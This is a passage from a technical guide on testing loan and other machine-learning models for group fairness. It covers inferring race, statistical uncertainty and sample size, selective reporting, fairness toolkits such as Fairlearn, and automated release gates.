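The researchers tested the correction on North Carolina's voter file, which records race. The true gap between Black and white voters in registration as Democrats was 54.6 points. The most popular BISG estimate was 24.1 points, and the corrected estimate was 48.5. This improvement may not carry over to loan decisions, since the test used party registration. The assumption would also fail if someone discriminated based on surnames themselves.

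Other researchers make fewer assumptions and report a range of possible gaps instead of one figure, but the range can be too wide to use. If the lender knows only the approvals and racial mix for the Tolleys and Vardens, group B's approval rate could be anywhere from 35 points lower than group A's to 31 points higher. If some applicants have stated their race, the lender can also compare the inferred gap with the actual gap among them, though they may differ from the other applicants.

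### Keeping the attribute away from the modelling team

The simplest arrangement is to give only a separate team access to the group data. Andrus and colleagues found that at some US financial institutions, a compliance team tests each finished model and sends it back if it discriminates. The modellers never see anyone's race and cannot tune the model to pass the test, but they also learn little about what went wrong.

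Airbnb and Meta brought in outside organisations to help with the computation. A company in the EU would need legal advice before doing the same, because Article 4a bars other parties from accessing the sensitive data.

LinkedIn built an encrypted system that runs between two of its own teams. A fairness team holds the information on race, and a product team holds the model's outputs. As Osoba and colleagues describe it, the main steps are:

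1. The fairness team computes BISG probabilities and combines them with the survey answers, having randomly changed about 5% of the answers so that nobody can be sure of any one person's.
2. Both teams encrypt the member IDs with their own secret keys. The order of the keys does not affect the result, so the teams can match records without revealing whose they are.
3. The product team encrypts each member's test result in a form that still allows addition and multiplication by a known number.
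4. The fairness team multiplies the encrypted results by the race probabilities and adds them up for each group.
5. The product team decrypts only the group figures, and the system keeps no records about individual members.

LinkedIn used the system on two ranking models and found no statistically significant differences. This shows that a large company can run such a measurement, but it is weaker evidence that the models are fair. Encryption does not correct errors in the BISG estimates, and step 4 uses the weighting method, which tends to understate gaps. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that uncertain race estimates push measured disparities towards zero and that their confidence intervals omit this uncertainty. One of the two tests also combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members, so it could have missed a problem affecting only one of those groups.

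Testing the code that runs between the teams took at least ten times as much effort as testing a comparable single-party system, so a small lender would probably do better with a separate compliance team and strict access rules.

### The risk to the people in the data

Collecting group data can harm the people a fairness test should protect. Someone could identify individuals in supposedly anonymous results, or the company could later use the data to target or exclude people. Osoba and colleagues accept that these harms fall hardest on marginalised groups and grow as a company collects more data and keeps it longer. When a company infers race, people may not know it has done so and cannot correct a wrong guess. One practitioner told Andrus and colleagues that their organisation would not infer race or sexual orientation without fully informed consent.

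Without data on group membership, the disparities remain and nobody can see them. In the loan example, 250 creditworthy people in group B are refused whether or not the lender measures the disparity. The company can considerably reduce the risk of holding the data by collecting less, deleting it sooner and restricting who sees it.

This reply is convincing only if the lender will act on the test result. If it intends to release the model whatever the test shows, collecting the data exposes applicants to a risk and gives them nothing in return. Before collecting the data, the lender should therefore decide what it will do if the model fails.

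### Testing without group labels

A team with no data on race can still test for differences by sex and age, since most companies have data on both. It can also run counterfactual tests, such as changing the name on an application, because these need no information about real applicants.

Area-level data can provide a rough warning. Some of the teams Holstein and colleagues interviewed had tried to use demographics for whole regions or organisations. The lender could compare true-positive rates in postcodes where many residents belong to group B with those in postcodes where few do. A large difference would be a reason to investigate, but it would not show whether the model treats group B worse or treats everyone in those postcodes worse. Finding no difference would prove little, since the model could still treat neighbours from different groups differently.

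Outside consultants who cannot see a client's data sometimes run its system on public datasets from a similar field. One practitioner instead worked with the client's staff to draw a causal diagram of how discrimination could enter the system, which required no personal data. Neither method measures the disparity among the client's own applicants, but either could show which groups and errors justify the effort of collecting group labels.

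## Sample size and statistical uncertainty

Once the lender has group labels, it can calculate the 15-point gap in true-positive rates. But that figure comes from one set of 10,000 applicants, and another set would have given a somewhat different figure. Before acting on a gap, the lender needs to know how much of it could be due to chance.

### The margin of error around a gap

The usual answer is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 samples. For the difference between two rates it is approximately

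gap ± 1.96 × √[*p*<sub>A</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>)/*n*<sub>A</sub> + *p*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>B</sub>)/*n*<sub>B</sub>]

where *p* is each group's rate and *n* is the number of people behind it. For true-positive rates, *n* counts only the applicants who would repay, 4,800 in group A and 1,000 in group B. The margin is then

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/4,800 + 0.75 × 0.25/1,000) = 0.028

or 2.8 points, so the interval runs from about 12 to 18 points. Chance is a very poor explanation for this gap, and even the low end is well above the lender's 5-point limit.

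Suppose the lender also has a group C, with only 50 repayers and the same 75% rate. The margin grows to 12 points and the interval runs from 3 to 27. The gap is probably real, since the interval excludes zero, but it could be below the limit or more than five times the limit. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from group C, so adding applicants from group A would not help.

The formula is an approximation that gets worse as groups get smaller. A version based on the Wilson interval, which is designed to work better in small samples, gives about 5 to 29 points for group C. This change of formula alone moves the low end from below the lender's limit to almost exactly on it. For group B, the two methods agree to within a tenth of a point. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) reports simulations using a different performance measure.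 The simple method's predictions were far off for small groups and closer for groups with about 200 people or more.

The interval also accounts only for chance variation in the sample, not for errors in inferred group labels, unreliable repayment records or a test set that differs from future applicants.

### How many people a test needs

Power is the probability that a test detects a gap of a given size if the gap exists. Teams commonly aim for 80%. With equal numbers in each group and the usual 5% significance level, the number needed per group is

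*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*<sub>A</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>) + *p*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>B</sub>)] / gap²

To detect a gap between 90% and 85%, the lender needs 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 680 repayers per group. Since 60% of applicants in group A and 50% in group B would repay, it needs about 1,140 applicants from group A and 1,370 from group B, or 2,500 in total. If it drew applicants at random from its whole pool, in which group B is a fifth, it would need about 4,600. The lender already has 4,800 repayers from group A, so it needs only 425 from group B, which would take about 850 applicants.

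*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives the same type of formula for several fairness measures. Its worked example is a model that predicts high income, with true-positive rates of 79% for white people and 68% for Black people. An audit would need 1,379 people to detect this 11-point gap, but only 855 to detect a 9-point gap in selection rates. Detecting the larger gap takes more people because the true-positive rate is calculated only from people who actually have high incomes.

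These calculations are for detecting any gap. Showing that a gap exceeds a limit takes a larger sample, because the required size depends on the inverse square of the difference between the gap and the limit. With a 5-point limit, the lender would need about 220 repayers per group to show that a true gap of 15 points is too large. For a true gap of 7 points, it would need about 4,500, far more than group B has. A team should therefore expect clear results when a gap is far above its limit, but unclear ones when the gap is close to it.

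Walston and colleagues, whose radiology review found that few studies reported results by group, also estimated how many patients such results require. For software that detects tuberculosis on chest X-rays, measuring an assumed sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points requires 139 tuberculosis patients of each sex. If 10% of the people tested have the disease, a dataset needs about 1,399 patients of each sex. By this standard, 14 of the 21 datasets they examined were probably too small.

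Even that standard is lenient for a fairness test, because it concerns the sensitivity for one sex, not the difference between the sexes. If two estimates are each accurate to within 5 points, the difference between them is accurate only to within about 7. With 139 patients per sex, a study would have roughly a one-in-four chance of detecting a gap between sensitivities of 90% and 85%. An 80% chance would require 680 cases per sex, which only two of the 21 datasets have if the disease is equally common in men and women.

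A larger sample doesn't reveal differences between groups if the team reports only an overall figure. In the earlier chest X-ray example, sensitivity could be as low as 66% for women when the average is 84%, whether the study had 100 patients or a million.

### Multiple comparisons

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no disparity. If a team runs 20 independent checks on a model with no disparities, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%. In practice, the checks overlap because the same applicants appear in the comparisons by sex, age and race, so the actual chance is usually somewhat lower.

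The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of checks. With 20 checks, each one uses a level of 0.25%, and the multiplier in the confidence interval rises from 1.96 to 3.02. Group B's interval is then about 11 to 19 points, still well above zero. Group C's interval widens to −4 to 34 points, which includes zero. The correction also nearly doubles the sample needed to detect a gap between 90% and 85%, from about 680 repayers per group to about 1,300.

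Correcting for multiple comparisons can hide a real disparity. In *Fairness Hacking*, Meding and Hagendorff (2023) trained a model on a US survey of medical spending to predict how much care people use. The true-positive rates of racial groups differed by 12.1 points, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 23.8. After they corrected for testing all 134 binary attributes in the data, the interval widened to between −9.3 and 33.4 points. Because it now included zero, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

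Hardly anyone would want to test 134 attributes for fairness, and a company hoping for a clean result could weaken the test for race by adding comparisons that nobody cares about. It is better to correct only for the number of comparisons among the short list of groups in the release test. A separate search of other groups needs no correction, as long as the team checks anything it finds on new data. A very strict correction is hard to justify in that search because a missed disparity means applicants lose loans, while a false alarm takes up some of the lender's staff time.

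### Small intersections and borrowed data

Groups shrink quickly as attributes are combined. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients. Of the 2,689 women, 620 are over 80, and only 6 of those are Hispanic. Nearly half of the 32 combinations of sex, age and race have fewer than 25 patients. In the clinical benchmark described in *KAISEN* (2026), the median group had 308 patients and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30.

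Some groups are too small for a disparity to be statistically significant, however badly the model treats them. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates that if a model refuses 90% of people overall, a group needs at least 35 members before even a 100% refusal rate is significant. If the model refuses 40% overall, which is close to the rate in the loan example, 8 people in a group of 10 must be refused for the disparity to be significant.

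Ferrara and colleagues also show that a fixed threshold that ignores group size can give inconsistent results. They split data on criminal defendants into training and test sets in 20 random ways and flagged any gap in selection rates above 10 percentage points. For one small group, this rule found a violation in roughly half of the splits. Their own test, which adapts to group size, consistently found none, but that may just mean the group was too small for the test to detect one. Their test also checks only whether the gap is zero, so in a very large group it can flag a difference too small to matter. Comparing the interval for the gap with a stated limit avoids both problems.

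Another approach is to borrow information from other groups. The estimate for a small group becomes a weighted average of its own rate and the rate that the rest of the data would suggest:

estimate = *w* × group's own rate + (1 − *w*) × overall rate, where *w* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²)

Here *σ* is the sampling error of the group's own rate and *τ* is how much true rates typically vary between groups. Suppose *τ* is 6 points. Group B's sampling error is 1.4 points, so its estimate barely moves, from 75% to 75.6%. Group C's sampling error is 6.1 points, so its estimate moves to 81.3%, about halfway to the overall rate of 87.4%.

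Herlihy and colleagues use a more flexible version that predicts each group's result from its race, age and sex, so the estimate for older Hispanic women draws mostly on data from other older people, other Hispanic people and other women. For groups of up to 25 patients, it was much more accurate than estimating each group separately. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower, about the same improvement as collecting 56% more data. That is still not enough for a reliable estimate from a group of six. The intervals for missed cases remained so wide that the researchers considered the samples too small for a conclusion and warned against reading the result as equal performance.

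Several organisations that use the same model can also share results. In *SureMap*, Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024) tested a method that needs only each organisation's group averages and sizes, not its raw data. They trained an income model on data from California and evaluated it in 50 other US states and territories. Pooling the results roughly halved the typical error compared with separate estimates, and improved 48 of the 50 evaluations.

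Borrowing pulls the groups' estimates together, which is a serious drawback for fairness testing. In the loan example, it shrinks group C's gap from 15 points to less than 9, even though the 75% rate may be accurate. Khodak and colleagues acknowledge that this bias could make a model look fairer than it is, and they stress the need for confidence intervals. A team that uses these methods should also publish the unadjusted rates.

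### Variation between training runs

Training involves randomness, so the same code and data can produce models with different disparities. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained a small neural network 50 times on census data to predict income. Overall performance varied little between runs, but the gaps in error rates between men and women varied a lot.

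The fairness gaps varied between runs mainly because of the order in which the network saw the training examples. When the researchers fixed the order and changed only the network's random starting values, the gaps in different runs rose and fell together during training, with an average correlation of 0.94. When they fixed the starting values and changed the order, the correlation was 0.04. High-earning women, the smallest group in the data, were almost twice as likely as any other group to have their predictions change during the later stages of training.

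Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, found a similar effect in a much larger speech recogniser. They adapted it six times, changing only the seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. The word error rate for Black speakers, the worst-served group, varied by 4.68 points across the six versions. The 95% interval for a single version was only 1.76 points wide, because it reflects only the choice of test recordings, not the randomness of training. Ordinary validation did not reveal this variation, since error rates on recordings like those used in training differed by just 0.04 points.

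The seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the disparity between ethnic groups, while a design choice, how heavily the system compresses the audio, accounted for 8.3%. Compression mattered more for disparities by age and sex. The seed's influence also weakened considerably when the training data was about twice as large and more varied.

The lender's interval of 12 to 18 points is still right for the model it tested, but it does not apply to the next version, even one retrained on the same data, so each new version needs its own test. Training variation matters most when a team compares two methods. If a technique for reducing bias lowers the gap from 15 points to 11 in one run, the drop may be due only to a new seed. The team should train the model several times with each method. Ganesh and colleagues found that copies of the model saved during a single run showed nearly the same spread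 as separate runs. Using saved copies takes much less computation, but they demonstrated the similarity only on small networks.

A team can also train 20 versions of a model and release the one with the smallest gap. This is reasonable if the versions are equally accurate, but the chosen version's gap will be small partly because of chance in that test set. The team should measure the gap again on applicants it did not use to choose the model.

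### Selective reporting

A team that has calculated many results can make a model look fair by publishing only the favorable ones. Meding and Hagendorff call this fairness hacking and describe two forms, selecting among groups and selecting among measures. In their medical spending data, 8 of 12 measures indicated bias against Black people and the other 4 indicated bias against white people for the same model, so someone could support either conclusion using only accurate numbers.

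The lender could do the same. It could truthfully report that precision differs by only 3.8 points and false-positive rates by 5, and leave out the 15-point gap in true-positive rates. It could merge group C with a larger group that the model treats well. It could also test only 30 repayers from group B, too few for the same 15-point gap to be statistically significant, and announce that it had found no significant difference. Less obvious choices also affect the results. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) cites research in which one model's fairness scores varied widely depending on decisions about design and evaluation.

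A team under pressure to release may sincerely prefer whichever measure the model passes. The best protection is to record the groups, the measure, the limit and the planned sample size in a dated document before anyone sees the results. Ferrara and colleagues also urge teams to report every measure they tested. Meding and Hagendorff are more cautious, because measures based on different ideas of fairness can contradict one another and confuse readers. They want teams that report every measure to explain why they dismissed some. An outsider who sees only one favourable measure, with no interval and no group sizes, has little reason to trust it.

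### Groups too small to judge

Teams often drop very small groups from the results or merge them into a category such as "other", which can hide the people a model serves worst. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends reporting the unadjusted gap, its interval, the size of the group and the smallest gap the test could reliably detect. It also recommends treating a group without a clear result as unresolved. In the paper's simulations, the test detected a 15-point gap in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 people and in 95% when it had 120.

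For the lender, such a report might look like this, with an invented group D added:

| | Group B | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers tested | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |
| True-positive rate | 75% | 75% | 88% |
| Gap from group A, in points | 15 | 15 | 2 |
| 95% interval | 12 to 18 | 3 to 27 | −7 to 11 |
| Smallest gap detectable with 80% power | 3 | 18 | 18 |
| Compared with the 5-point limit | Above | Unresolved | Unresolved |

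Group D's result is the easiest to misreport because the measured gap is only 2 points. The true gap could be 11 points, and the test had only about a 17% chance of detecting a gap of 5. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), a health-care company's published method, allows differences of up to 5 points and treats a result as inconclusive if the power to detect such a difference is below 80%.

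An "unresolved" result should lead to further work. For an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap, the lender would need about 425 repayers from group C, more than eight times as many as it has. It may get closer by running the new model on past applicants whose outcomes it knows, provided it did not train the model on them. It could also combine group C with a similar group, if it has a good reason to expect the model to treat them alike.

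If the group will always be too small, the lender has to rely on other evidence. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* suggests examining the features the model uses, how group membership could affect the outcome, and how the organisation makes decisions in practice. In group C, which has 50 repayers, a loan officer could also read the file of every creditworthy applicant the model refused, since there are only about a dozen.

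## Software tools for fairness testing

A developer who has the outcomes, decisions and group labels can produce the loan table in a few lines of code, using a free library called a fairness toolkit. These toolkits calculate measures such as the true-positive rate for each group and the gaps between groups, and many include methods for reducing a gap. The lender still has to choose the groups, the outcome, the measure and the limit.

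### What the toolkits compute

The five toolkits below all compare each person's correct outcome with the model's decision.

| Toolkit | What else the user supplies | What it produces | Methods to reduce disparities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn | Group labels, a list of measures and, optionally, a factor to hold constant | Each measure by group, with gaps, ratios and confidence intervals | Yes |
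| AI Fairness 360 | Group labels, the "privileged" group and the favourable outcome | More than 70 measures, many of them comparing two groups | Yes |
| Aequitas | A column for each protected attribute | An audit of the model by group | Yes |
| Fairness Indicators | The groups to compare | Interactive charts of measures by group | No |
| OxonFair | Group labels and, optionally, a factor to hold constant | Measures overall, by group and as gaps | Yes |

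IBM's toolkit has the most measures. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) describes 71 of them, along with nine algorithms for reducing bias. The user has to specify the protected attribute's column, the historically advantaged group and the favourable outcome, which for the loan model would be the group column, group A and approval. Bellamy and colleagues included so many measures because no single one suits every context, and they leave the choice to people who know the subject. A lender that has not already chosen a measure can therefore end up with 71 results and no way to decide which to use.

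Aequitas needs a table with one row per person, containing the correct label, the model's score and the protected attributes. Bellamy and colleagues note that it also has a "fairness tree", a chart that helps users pick a measure. Its licence did not allow commercial use in 2018, but the *Aequitas* page on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, now lists the permissive MIT licence. In *Aequitas Flow*, Jesus, Saleiro and colleagues (2024) added functions for training fairer models and comparing methods.

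Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024) present *OxonFair*, a University of Oxford toolkit that works with text and images as well as tables. It has separate functions for overall performance, performance by group and standard fairness measures. They recommend that data scientists concentrate on performance by group, because it directly shows harms such as a low selection rate. A lender could also hold a factor such as loan size constant when comparing groups. Fairness Indicators, part of Google's TensorFlow project, only measures disparities.

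Commercial vendors publish fairness functions too. Oracle's open library, Guardian AI, has functions for measuring and reducing bias. According to its *Release Notes*, version 1.3.0, of March 2025, added a check on whether a language model writes more toxic text about one group than about another. Before using any vendor's functions, a lender should find out where the calculation runs. If it runs on the vendor's servers, the lender may be giving another company data on which groups its applicants belong to, which Article 4a of the EU's AI Act can forbid. The same problem arises with websites that analyse uploaded data, such as the one Aequitas offered in 2018.

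### The loan table in Fairlearn

The following Python code rebuilds the 10,000 applicants from the counts in the first section and calculates the measures for each group.

```python
import pandas as pd
from sklearn.metrics import accuracy_score, precision_score
from fairlearn.metrics import (MetricFrame, count, selection_rate,
                               true_positive_rate, false_positive_rate)

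# group, would repay, approved, number of applicants
cells = [("A", 1, 1, 4320), ("A", 1, 0, 480), ("A", 0, 1, 640), ("A", 0, 0, 2560),
         ("B", 1, 1, 750),  ("B", 1, 0, 250), ("B", 0, 1, 150), ("B", 0, 0, 850)]
df = pd.DataFrame([(g, y, d) for g, y, d, n in cells for _ in range(n)],
                  columns=["group", "repay", "approved"])

table = MetricFrame(
    metrics={"applicants": count, "selection rate": selection_rate,
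             "true-positive rate": true_positive_rate,
             "false-positive rate": false_positive_rate,
             "precision": precision_score, "accuracy": accuracy_score},
    y_true=df["repay"], y_pred=df["approved"], sensitive_features=df["group"])

print(table.by_group)
print(table.difference())
```

A real test would load the applicants from a file and keep only the second half of the code. The first print command shows the two group columns of the loan table, and the second shows the gaps, including 0.17 for selection rates and 0.15 for true-positive rates. Fairlearn can also compare combinations of groups and estimate confidence intervals. It estimates the intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a random sample of applicants from the test set, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the table for each sample.

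By default, the gap is the highest group's rate minus the lowest group's, so it can never be negative. This is misleading with many small groups, though harmless with two large ones. Suppose a lender tests five groups with 50 repayers each, and the model's true approval rate for repayers is 90% in every group. Chance alone would make the gap about 10 points on average, twice the lender's limit.

The code will also run without a warning on training data instead of a test set. Delaney and colleagues used a Fairlearn method to train a decision tree to have equal true-positive rates across groups. The gap in these rates was zero on the training data but 8.8 points on new data. The tree had memorised the training examples and classified them all correctly, so its error rate on them was zero for every group.

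### Tools that generate test inputs

Some research tools make up their own applicants and look for cases where the model discriminates. They are mostly recent. Chen and colleagues, whose survey covers 100 papers on fairness testing, found that 89% of the publications had appeared since 2019. One common target is causal fairness, which requires that changing only the protected attribute never changes the decision. A violation is a pair of applications *i* and *j* for which

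*x*<sub>i</sub> = *x*<sub>j</sub>, *g*<sub>i</sub> ≠ *g*<sub>j</sub> and *D*<sub>i</sub> ≠ *D*<sub>j</sub>

where *x* is everything in the application except the protected attribute *g*, and *D* is the model's decision.

Themis, an early tool of this kind, generates its tests automatically. For a loan model that takes sex as an input, the basic procedure is:

1. List every field in the application and its allowed values, such as income from 0 to 200,000.
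2. Choose a random value for every field except sex.
3. Make one copy of the application for each sex, leaving everything else the same.
4. Run the model on all the copies.
5. If the decisions differ, save the application as a violation.
6. Repeat until the share of applications with a violation is precise enough.

If 30 of 1,000 random applications produced different decisions, the estimated share would be 3%, give or take about 1 percentage point. The developer would also have 30 examples to investigate, which a table of group rates doesn't provide. More advanced generators search near the violations already found, because similar applications are likely to produce more violations.

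Like other counterfactual tests, the method needs no data on real applicants, but it can miss most of what the loan table shows. If the lender removes sex from the model's inputs, the copies in step 3 become identical and the test finds no violations, even if the model still disadvantages women through other fields. Chen and colleagues list this as the main weakness of causal fairness. Random values can also produce impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience, so the 3% is a poor estimate of how often real applicants receive a different decision because of their sex. Using real applications in step 2 would largely fix this second problem.

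The names of these tools are easy to confuse. Aequitas is also the name of a test generator by Udeshi and colleagues, and Themis-ML, a toolkit of measures and mitigation methods, is unrelated to Themis.

### Releases and maintenance

Of the three best-documented toolkits, only Fairlearn has had a recent release. Version 0.14.0 came out on 7 June 2026, according to piwheels' *fairlearn* page, and Fairlearn's *Installation and version guide* already has an entry for 0.15.0. The newest version of AI Fairness 360 is 0.6.1, which piwheels' *aif360* page dates to 8 April 2024, and PyPI showed no later release in October 2026. IBM has not formally closed the project, but Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source software, recorded about 200 unresolved issues. Aequitas reached version 1.0.0 on 30 January 2024, according to Safety CLI's *Aequitas* page, and had no newer stable release almost two years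 later. It still had nearly 5,000 downloads a week, according to Cloudsmith's *aequitas* page.

A toolkit's popularity is a poor guide to whether it is still maintained. In June 2024, AI Fairness 360 had about 2,400 stars on GitHub and Fairlearn had about 1,900, but AI Fairness 360 has not had a release since April 2024.

A fairness toolkit needs active maintainers to fix faults and keep it compatible with other software, even though the formulas it uses, such as the true-positive rate, don't change. Fairlearn's *v0.12.0* release notes list changes that made it work with a new version of scikit-learn, the standard Python library for machine learning. The same release fixed a bootstrapping fault that occurred when some people's group labels were missing, which is common when lenders let applicants choose whether to state their race.

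Most open-source fairness projects are less well maintained than Fairlearn. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (Mim, 2025) found that only 20 of 62 were actively maintained. *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (Mim, Zohra and colleagues, 2025) reports the same share, about a third, as of 2024, counting a project as active if anyone had changed its code in the past year. A toolkit from a research paper may well stop working within a few years, but a team needs only one working tool, so the low figure does not mean that developers have too few to choose from.

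*What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (Mim, Vares and colleagues, 2025) found that 53% of the fairness tool projects it studied became inactive within three years. Projects from companies and other non-academic organisations were the most stable. On average, active projects had about 14 more contributors than inactive ones and had accepted about 195 more proposed changes. Owners made a slightly larger share of the changes in inactive projects, but that difference could be due to chance.

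It seems plausible that a project with many contributors survives when one of them leaves, but this comparison is weak evidence for it. The researchers classified projects as active or inactive using a program whose inputs included the number of contributors and accepted changes, so active projects were likely to score higher on both. Successful projects also attract contributors, so the higher numbers may be a result of survival as much as a cause.

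### How practitioners use toolkits

*Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) is the closest look at toolkits in use, though it is now several years old. Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues watched 11 practitioners who had faced fairness problems at work but had never used a fairness toolkit. The participants first built a model to predict which students at Portuguese secondary schools needed tutoring. They then spent about half an hour exploring Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, and tried to apply one of them while thinking aloud.

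Nine of the 11 participants assumed that sex was a sensitive attribute. Seven participants tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring columns such as sex, and none of them considered whether other columns could reveal the same information. Seven participants first set up the task as predicting a number, but five of them changed it to a yes-or-no prediction after seeing that the toolkits supported this better. When writing code, most copied examples from the tutorials, and only one tried to think through what the choice of measure or attribute would mean for the students.

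Deng and colleagues also ran an online survey. Fifty-six people completed at least one section, but only 21 finished the survey, so the number of answers varies by question. Fourteen of 24 said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem. Only 5 of 31 said their organisation had a defined process for fairness, and 22 of 24 considered demand from stakeholders important in deciding whether to test.

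These results describe first-time users under time pressure, and the toolkits have changed since, including a Fairlearn dashboard that many participants used and its developers have dropped. The habit of choosing whatever the tool makes easiest is less likely to have disappeared, because it came more from deadlines and a lack of training than from a particular version of the software.

In *From Expectation to Habit*, Voria, Lambiase and colleagues (2024) analysed 181 responses to a standard technology-adoption questionnaire to find out what leads people to adopt fairness toolkits. The strongest predictor of intending to use a toolkit was expecting it to be useful, with a standardised coefficient of 0.47 (1 would mean that the two rise and fall in equal proportion). Habit came second, at 0.32. The strongest predictor of actual use was habit, at 0.54, while intention had a smaller coefficient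 of 0.16. The survey found no clear effect of ease of use, colleagues' opinions or organisational support.

The link between habit and use is almost circular, since people who use a toolkit regularly will report both. All answers were self-reported over a few days, so they cannot show whether habit or use came first. The sample was also unusual. The researchers recruited through Prolific, a paid online panel, accepted only people whose earlier survey answers had all been approved, and gave priority to those who already knew fairness toolkits. Four in five participants were men, and 63% came from the United States or the United Kingdom.

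This selection makes the finding on organisational support especially doubtful. Developers whose employers never mention fairness are less likely to know the toolkits, so the survey would have missed many of the people for whom support might matter most. The finding also conflicts with the interviews on why teams skip fairness tests, in which practitioners repeatedly said that fairness work depended on a formal requirement. The survey is therefore not good evidence that a requirement makes no difference.

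### False assurance

Critics object that toolkits reduce fairness to a few numbers and can make an unfair model look acceptable. For example, AI Fairness 360 includes the average odds difference, which is the mean of the gaps between two groups in true-positive and false-positive rates. For the loan model, with group A's rates subtracted from group B's, it is (−15 − 5) / 2, or −10 points. If the lender retrains the model and group B's false-positive rate rises from 15% to 35% while the other rates stay the same, the gaps become −15 and +15 points, which average to zero. The model would get a perfect score on this measure while refusing a quarter of group B's creditworthy applicants and approving many more who cannot repay than before.

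The think-aloud study offers some support for the objection. Participants changed the problem to fit the toolkit and copied choices someone else had made for a different dataset. But the most serious mistake, removing the sex column, came from assumptions participants made while preparing the data. A toolkit could have exposed this mistake. If they had kept the column for testing and printed the results by sex, they would have seen whether removing it from the model's inputs had closed the gap. Deng and colleagues did not measure whether participants became overconfident in their models, so false assurance remains a reasonable worry, but there is no direct evidence of how often it occurs.

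Defenders reply that a limited measurement is better than none, because the overall accuracy alone would hide the gap from the lender. This argument is convincing when the test finds a gap, since even an imperfect measure gives the lender a reason to investigate. It is much weaker when the model passes. The health-care program that predicted costs would have passed a test based on costs, and its users might then have stopped looking for bias.

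On balance, the arguments for using a toolkit outweigh those against it, provided the team chooses its fairness measure before testing and reports the rates for each group instead of a single score. When a model passes, the team should record which groups and harms the test did not cover. Otherwise a colleague may later take "passed the Fairlearn test" to mean that the model is fair.

### Choosing a tool

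Any correct toolkit will give 75% for group B's true-positive rate, so the choice depends mostly on practical matters:

- **Type of model.** Mim, Zohra and colleagues found that 52 of the 62 projects support classification, which includes yes-or-no decisions. Only 34 support models that predict a number, and 10 support language models.
- **Results by group.** The tool should show every group's size and rates, handle more than two groups and calculate confidence intervals.
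- **Location of the data.** Software that runs on the lender's own computers avoids sending group labels to another company.
- **Maintenance.** A release within the past year and several active contributors are good signs. The tool also has to work with the team's current version of Python and its libraries.
- **Licence.** It must allow commercial use.

The lender need not consider whether a tool can also reduce bias, because it can measure bias with one tool and correct the model with another. Thirty of the 62 projects only measure bias.

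Fairlearn is the best starting point for the loan model because it meets all these criteria and had a release in 2026. AI Fairness 360 is still useful to a team that needs one of its rarer measures, but Deng and colleagues note that IBM advises using it only for allocation or risk assessment with clearly defined protected attributes. A team that wants only the rates in the loan table could calculate them in its own code, since each is a simple division.

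The team should first run the loan counts through whichever tool it chooses and check the results against the known answers. If group B's true-positive rate comes out as 83.3% instead of 75%, for example, someone has probably swapped the outcome and decision columns, because 83.3% is the group's precision.

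## Adding fairness tests to the release process

The Fairlearn code for the loan model runs in seconds, but a developer has to remember to run it. Developers of ordinary software avoid this problem with continuous integration, in which a server runs the tests automatically whenever someone changes the code. A release gate serves the same purpose for models by preventing the lender from putting a new version into use until it passes the fairness test or a named person formally excuses it.

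### The steps in order

1. Write the requirement. The lender already has one, which limits the gap in true-positive rates to 5 percentage points.
2. Freeze a test set. The team sets aside applicants with known outcomes and group labels, gives the set a version number and never trains on it.
3. Store the measures with each model version, so that anyone can later look up the rates of the model that made a particular decision.
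4. Set the pass rule, including what happens when a group is too small to judge.
5. Run the test automatically on every candidate model. This includes models retrained with unchanged code, since a new random seed alone can change the gap.
6. Name the person who may grant an exception.
7. Record the result, the size of each group, the decision and who made it.
8. Repeat the test on live data after release.

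Step 2 is easy to get wrong. Harrison, Bryson and colleagues (2024), in *JupyterLab in Retrograde*, point out that data scientists often drop the demographic columns while cleaning their data, which makes it impossible to compare groups later. The team should therefore attach the labels to the test set before anyone starts building a model.

Automating fairness tests is the easy part of adding them to the release process. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines*, Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a release gate from widely used tools. MLflow stores each model version with its results, GitHub Actions runs the check, and a short policy file holds the rules. The gate blocks a model if selection rates, true-positive rates or false-positive rates differ between men and women by more than 5 percentage points. The fairness check took 41 seconds per model.

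### A configuration for the loan model

The lender's policy file could look like this:

```yaml
model: loan-approval
test_set: applicants-2026-09       # frozen, never used in training
test_set_expires: 2027-09-30
groups: [A, B, C]
measure: true_positive_rate
limit: 0.05                        # largest allowed gap
also_store: [selection_rate, false_positive_rate, precision]
exceptions:
  granted_by: head_of_credit_risk  # not on the modelling team
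  longest: 90 days
```

The server then applies it to each candidate:

```text
for each group:
    gap = highest group's rate - this group's rate
    lower, upper = 95% confidence interval for the gap
    if upper <= limit:      result = pass
    else if lower > limit:  result = fail
    else:                   result = unresolved
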